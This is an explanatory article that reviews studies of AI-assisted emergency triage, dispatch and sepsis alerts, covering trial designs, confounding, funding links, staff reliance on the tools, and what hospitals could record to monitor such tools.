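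Any department can identify more critically ill patients by rating more people as urgent. Here nurses identified more of them while giving the two most urgent levels to a smaller share of patients, which suggests that they sorted patients better. They did not get better at identifying patients who needed emergency surgery.

Waits also fell, most of all for high-urgency patients, who moved on to critical care more than two hours sooner, according to the news report *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025). Chest pain became more common among patients assigned to the least urgent levels. If the tool was right about those patients, they avoided a long and unnecessary wait. But the study did not follow patients after they left, so it could have missed someone who went home with an undiagnosed heart attack and died a week later.

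### Agreeing with the tool

Nurses differed in how often they agreed with the tool. Those who agreed often generally identified high-risk patients better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse than the tool. So some of the variation between nurses now came from how readily they accepted advice rather than from how they judged patients.

This new variation can be large. Suppose, using invented acceptance rates, that one nurse assigns the recommended level to 95% of patients and another to 60%. If they saw the same patients, they would give different ratings to at least 35% of them, which is more than the 20% on which two nurses typically disagree without a tool. Only one triage nurse rated each patient, so the study can't show whether the nurses became more consistent overall.

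Agreeing with the tool more often also wouldn't necessarily improve the other nurses' triage. Taylor and colleagues point out that the high-agreement nurses may simply have been better at triage. Suppose the tool is right about 80% of patients, one nurse is right about 85% and another about 60%, and their errors are independent. Even if neither nurse looks at the tool's ratings, the better nurse and the tool will both be right about 68% of patients, compared with 48% for the other nurse and the tool.

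The high-agreement nurses could only have done better than the tool by overriding it when it was wrong. A manager who told everyone to accept every recommendation would lose those corrections. It would be more useful to find out which patients the low-agreement nurses overrode the tool for, and whether those overrides were correct.

### What else changed in the meantime

A before-and-after study cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything else that changed when it was introduced. Each department's two six-month periods fell in opposite halves of the year, so one period might have had more influenza and the other more injuries. The departments started at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, which reduces this problem a little, but three start dates are too few to average out seasonal differences. The coronavirus pandemic was also changing who came to hospital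 during those years.

The number of visits rose by 9.6%. If the extra patients had minor complaints, the share at levels 4 and 5 would have risen even if the tool had no effect. But nurses assigned 12,366 more patients to those levels than before, while the total number of patients rose by only 7,840. Even if every extra patient had a minor complaint, that would leave more than 4,500 of the increase unexplained, so the nurses' ratings or the mix of complaints among the other patients must also have changed.

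After adjusting for other differences, the fall in median stay was 15.6 minutes rather than 19. But an adjustment can only account for what the researchers recorded, and the data might not include changes such as a new manager or a faster laboratory. A stronger design would have been to introduce the tool at many hospitals in random order and compare those that had it with those still waiting.

The manufacturer also funded the study. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* reports that the diagnostics company Beckman Coulter bought the tool, TriageGO, and the company formed around it. Such links don't always appear as grants. In *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*, Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) declare no research grant, but three of them list Beckman Coulter as an employer or affiliation. The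 funding gives the people who chose the outcomes and analyses a reason to prefer a favourable answer, though it doesn't make the results wrong. A repeat by an independent team would therefore be worth more than another study by the same one.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, used it to test a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen. When the model identified a possible cardiac arrest, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. They randomised 5,242 calls, of which 654 were cardiac arrests that met the trial's other conditions.

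| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Yet across all the calls it processed, the model recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. From those two figures alone, one would have expected the alerts to save lives.

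False alarms are a likely reason the alerts made so little difference. More than four in five of the randomised alerts concerned patients who were not in cardiac arrest. When the arrest was real, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised it about 20 seconds later on average, while those whose alert was hidden took about 22 seconds from the same point. Obeying every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests but would have required 1,519 extra ambulance dispatches, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free.

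The trial could also have shown only a small benefit, because it randomised only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of those arrests unaided. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial around a difference of 10 percentage points, but even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5. A rough calculation from their figures puts the effect between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 7, so the alerts may have had a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect.

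The model was out of service so often that it processed only three-quarters of the calls, a fault that no accuracy test would have found.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies published since 2021 and found 18, only two of them randomised trials. One was the Copenhagen trial. The other, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), took place at two Swedish dispatch centres and concerned moments when one ambulance became free while several lower-priority patients were waiting.

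The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. In half the cases, chosen at random, the program then marked the patient it rated most at risk. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs, once a crew had measured them, gave the highest score on a standard warning scale.

| How the patient was chosen | Correct |
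|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers alone | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the program | 68.3% |
| Always following the program (estimated) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers alone did about 7 points better than chance, and the program nearly doubled that advantage. But the result was only just significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers they used to fill in missing vital signs could make it non-significant. They stopped at 1,245 decisions instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may also have repeated the process when they were randomly assigned to work without the program's advice, since 200 of the 350 discarded attempts had first been assigned to that group. Lee, Kim and Chang rate the trial's risk of bias as high and have some concerns about the Copenhagen trial.

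The Swedish dispatchers used the advice, unlike those in Copenhagen. They sent the ambulance to the program's first choice 81% of the time when they could see that choice and 54% of the time when they couldn't. The two groups may have responded differently because the Swedish dispatchers asked the program for help with a decision they had to make anyway, while the Danish program interrupted dispatchers with warnings that were usually false.

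However, the Swedish dispatchers were no better at telling good advice from bad. The program showed whether its confidence was high or low, and its first choice was correct 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low. Dispatchers followed that choice almost equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%).

### Sepsis alerts

Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, provided hospitals with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had the condition. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

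A more encouraging result came from TREWS, a machine-learning system at five American hospitals. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower for patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for those whose alert was not confirmed in that time.

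This comparison has the same weakness as the one between high-agreement and low-agreement nurses. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner on a quiet shift, or when the patient has a typical case that is easier to treat. Those patients might have survived more often even without an alert. The study also can't show how many patients would have died without the system.

Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, with about 60,000 patients. Forty-five wards in five Saudi hospitals switched on a sepsis alert in random order. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower, in relative terms, with the alert. This is stronger evidence than the TREWS study, and the system was much simpler, using a fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The patients were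 on wards, so the benefit may differ in an emergency department, where staff are already watching for sepsis in new arrivals.

### Better care without better outcomes

AI support can improve the care staff give without measurably improving patients' outcomes. The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) summarises RAPIDxAI, a trial that randomised groups of emergency patients to AI support or usual care. The patients had raised levels of troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle. More patients received evidence-based care with AI support, but their heart-related outcomes after six months were no better than with usual care.

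2 Minute Medicine, a medical news service, reports on another trial, in which Lin and colleagues randomised 43,234 patients to AI-assisted reading of electrocardiograms or standard care. With the AI, patients with one type of heart attack had their blocked artery opened sooner. This is a more convincing sign of benefit than a shorter stay in the department, because faster treatment matters a great deal for these patients, but it does not show that more of them survived.

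Most triage research does not measure patients' outcomes. In *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, Hong, Crowder and colleagues reviewed 40 studies, covering research up to April 2026, and described the effect on clinical outcomes as poorly defined. Another review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, found that most studies took place at a single centre.

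### A study that reports far fewer deaths

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a large effect on deaths. Over 23 days in 2024, nurses at a hospital in Istanbul triaged 6,000 patients with each of three systems: an AI system called Infermedica, the ESI and the Manchester Triage System. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI than with the Manchester system, and 39% lower than with the ESI.

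The three groups differed in how ill the patients were:

| Risk group | AI | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 59.3% | 49.5% | 40.6% |
| Moderate | 30.8% | 40.3% | 39.4% |
| Poor | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

Boğa says that a common standard, based on vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, determined patients' risk groups under all three systems. If so, the Manchester group had twice as many high-risk patients from the start, which is practically impossible with 6,000 people randomly assigned to each group. Boğa also attributes the difference to the AI's own sorting. If that is right, the risk categories partly reflect the triage method and can't show whether the groups were alike beforehand.

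If the triage method made no difference, and 10% of poor-risk, 1% of moderate-risk and 0.1% of good-risk patients died, the death rate would be 1.4% in the AI group, 1.5% in the ESI group and 2.4% in the Manchester group. The odds ratios would be about 0.92 against the ESI and 0.55 against the Manchester system. Differences in the mix of patients could produce much of the AI group's apparent advantage over the Manchester system, but very little of its advantage over the ESI. Boğa also adjusted for vital signs and triage category, which should already have removed part of this confounding.

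Other confounding is possible. The paper describes the study as both randomised and observational, and Boğa acknowledges that enthusiasm for the new system may have affected how staff worked. All three groups shared one department, so if doctors saw patients in the AI group sooner, other patients may have waited longer. The comparison would then exaggerate how much a hospital could gain by using the AI for everybody.

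Some of the figures look doubtful for reasons other than confounding. The odds ratio of 0.39 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.47. An interval that narrow would require roughly 150 deaths in the AI group and 370 in the Manchester group, or 6% of its patients. So many deaths are hard to believe in a study that excluded patients who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment.

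The error rates have a similar problem. Two physicians reviewed 300 charts from each group, and the paper gives error rates of 0.93%, 2.17% and 2.70%. No whole number of charts out of 300 gives any of these percentages. The nearest counts are three errors for the AI and eight for the Manchester system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the paper applies the percentages to all 6,000 patients and reports a highly significant result. Until other researchers have checked the data, the study is not a sound basis for expecting AI triage to reduce deaths.

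### How staff change with use

Even a well-run trial's results can become out of date as people keep using an algorithm. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people change with continued use. It proposes measuring four effects. In an invented example, nurses who have never used a program rate 80% of patients correctly. Nurses using it for the first time rate 88% correctly, those who have used it for six months 84%, and those who lose it after six months 76%.

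| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never used | +8 points |
| Habituation | Six months' use against first use | −4 points |
| Global | Six months' use against never used | +4 points |
| Skilling | Program removed after six months against never used | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A short trial would show the 8 points but miss both the decline and the loss of skill. The loss of skill matters if the program is out of service as often as the one in Copenhagen.

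The two dispatch trials randomised calls or decisions rather than staff, so the same dispatcher worked sometimes with the advice and sometimes without it. If the Danish dispatchers had learned from false alerts to ignore the model, the trial could not have shown how they would have responded when it was new. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising the staff instead. Some would always have the program, some would never have it, and two other groups would start or stop using it, respectively, at staggered times. This design needs more staff than a simple trial, but several hospitals could run it together.

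Spangler and colleagues found no significant change over time in how often dispatchers followed the program, but they estimated that the odds of their following it fell by 2% a month (p = 0.07). If that decline were real, it would reduce acceptance from 85% to about 73% over three years. They also found no sign that dispatchers had learned from the program and become better at deciding without it.

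### What to record

A hospital that can't run a trial can still collect most of the data it needs to notice a problem. It should start collecting several months before it begins using the program, because it can't reconstruct some of these measures later.

| What to record | How | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between staff | A noise audit twice a year, with and without the program | Agreement rises but accuracy doesn't |
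| Acceptance of right and wrong advice | The nurse's rating before and after the advice, and what later happened to the patient | Staff accept wrong advice nearly as often as right advice |
| Missed cases | Seriously ill patients at levels 3 to 5, including those who went home and came back or died | Misses rise, or concentrate in one illness |
| Delays | Time to a doctor and to treatment, with a separate figure for the seriously ill | The average falls while the sickest wait longer |
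| Results by patient group | Missed cases and delays by age, sex, race, language and main complaint | One group gains much less than the others, or loses |
| Drift | All of these by month, with the date of every update and every outage | A steady change, or a jump after an update |

Language belongs on the list because language barriers have been linked to errors in service. Lee, Kim and Chang cite a later study of a cardiac arrest model's errors, in which missed arrests were often associated with language barriers, misleading descriptions of symptoms, or callers who said the patient was breathing normally. An overall detection rate would not show whether a model regularly misses arrests when callers speak the local language poorly.

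Missed cases are the most important measure, but changes in them take a long time to detect. Suppose a department sees 30,000 patients a year, of whom 600 are critically ill, and its nurses put 80% of those at level 1 or 2. With only 50 such patients a month, chance alone will move the monthly figure between about 69% and 91%. Even a full year's figure could be off by 3 points, so the department would struggle to detect a fall of 4 points, about the whole gain in the three American departments. For a group that makes up a tenth of the department's patients, the yearly figure could be off by 10 points. Hospitals that use the same program therefore need to pool their results.

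The rate at which nurses accept the program's advice gives an earlier warning, because the department can measure it for all 2,500 patients a month, to within about 2 percentage points. A sudden rise could mean that nurses have stopped checking the advice, and a fall could mean that they have stopped believing it. Either change is a reason to review charts straight away, though neither proves that patients are coming to harm.

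The program can also distort the results the hospital uses to judge it. If it flags a patient and prompt treatment keeps that patient out of intensive care, the flag will look like a false alarm. A high triage level might also make doctors more likely to admit someone to intensive care, which would make the program's rating look correct. Spangler and colleagues reduced this problem by judging each decision mainly on the first vital signs the ambulance crew measured. A hospital could also use measurements from before treatment and have clinicians review a sample of charts without seeing the program's rating.

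The Swedish team also had a committee that tracked how well the program's scores matched patients' later condition. When the match seemed to be weakening early in the trial, the team retrained the model on newer data. A hospital should decide in advance who will watch for this and what result would lead them to switch the program off. Outages can help them judge whether to do so. When outages are spread randomly across the day and across dispatchers, as they were in Copenhagen, the hours without the program show how staff now perform on their own.
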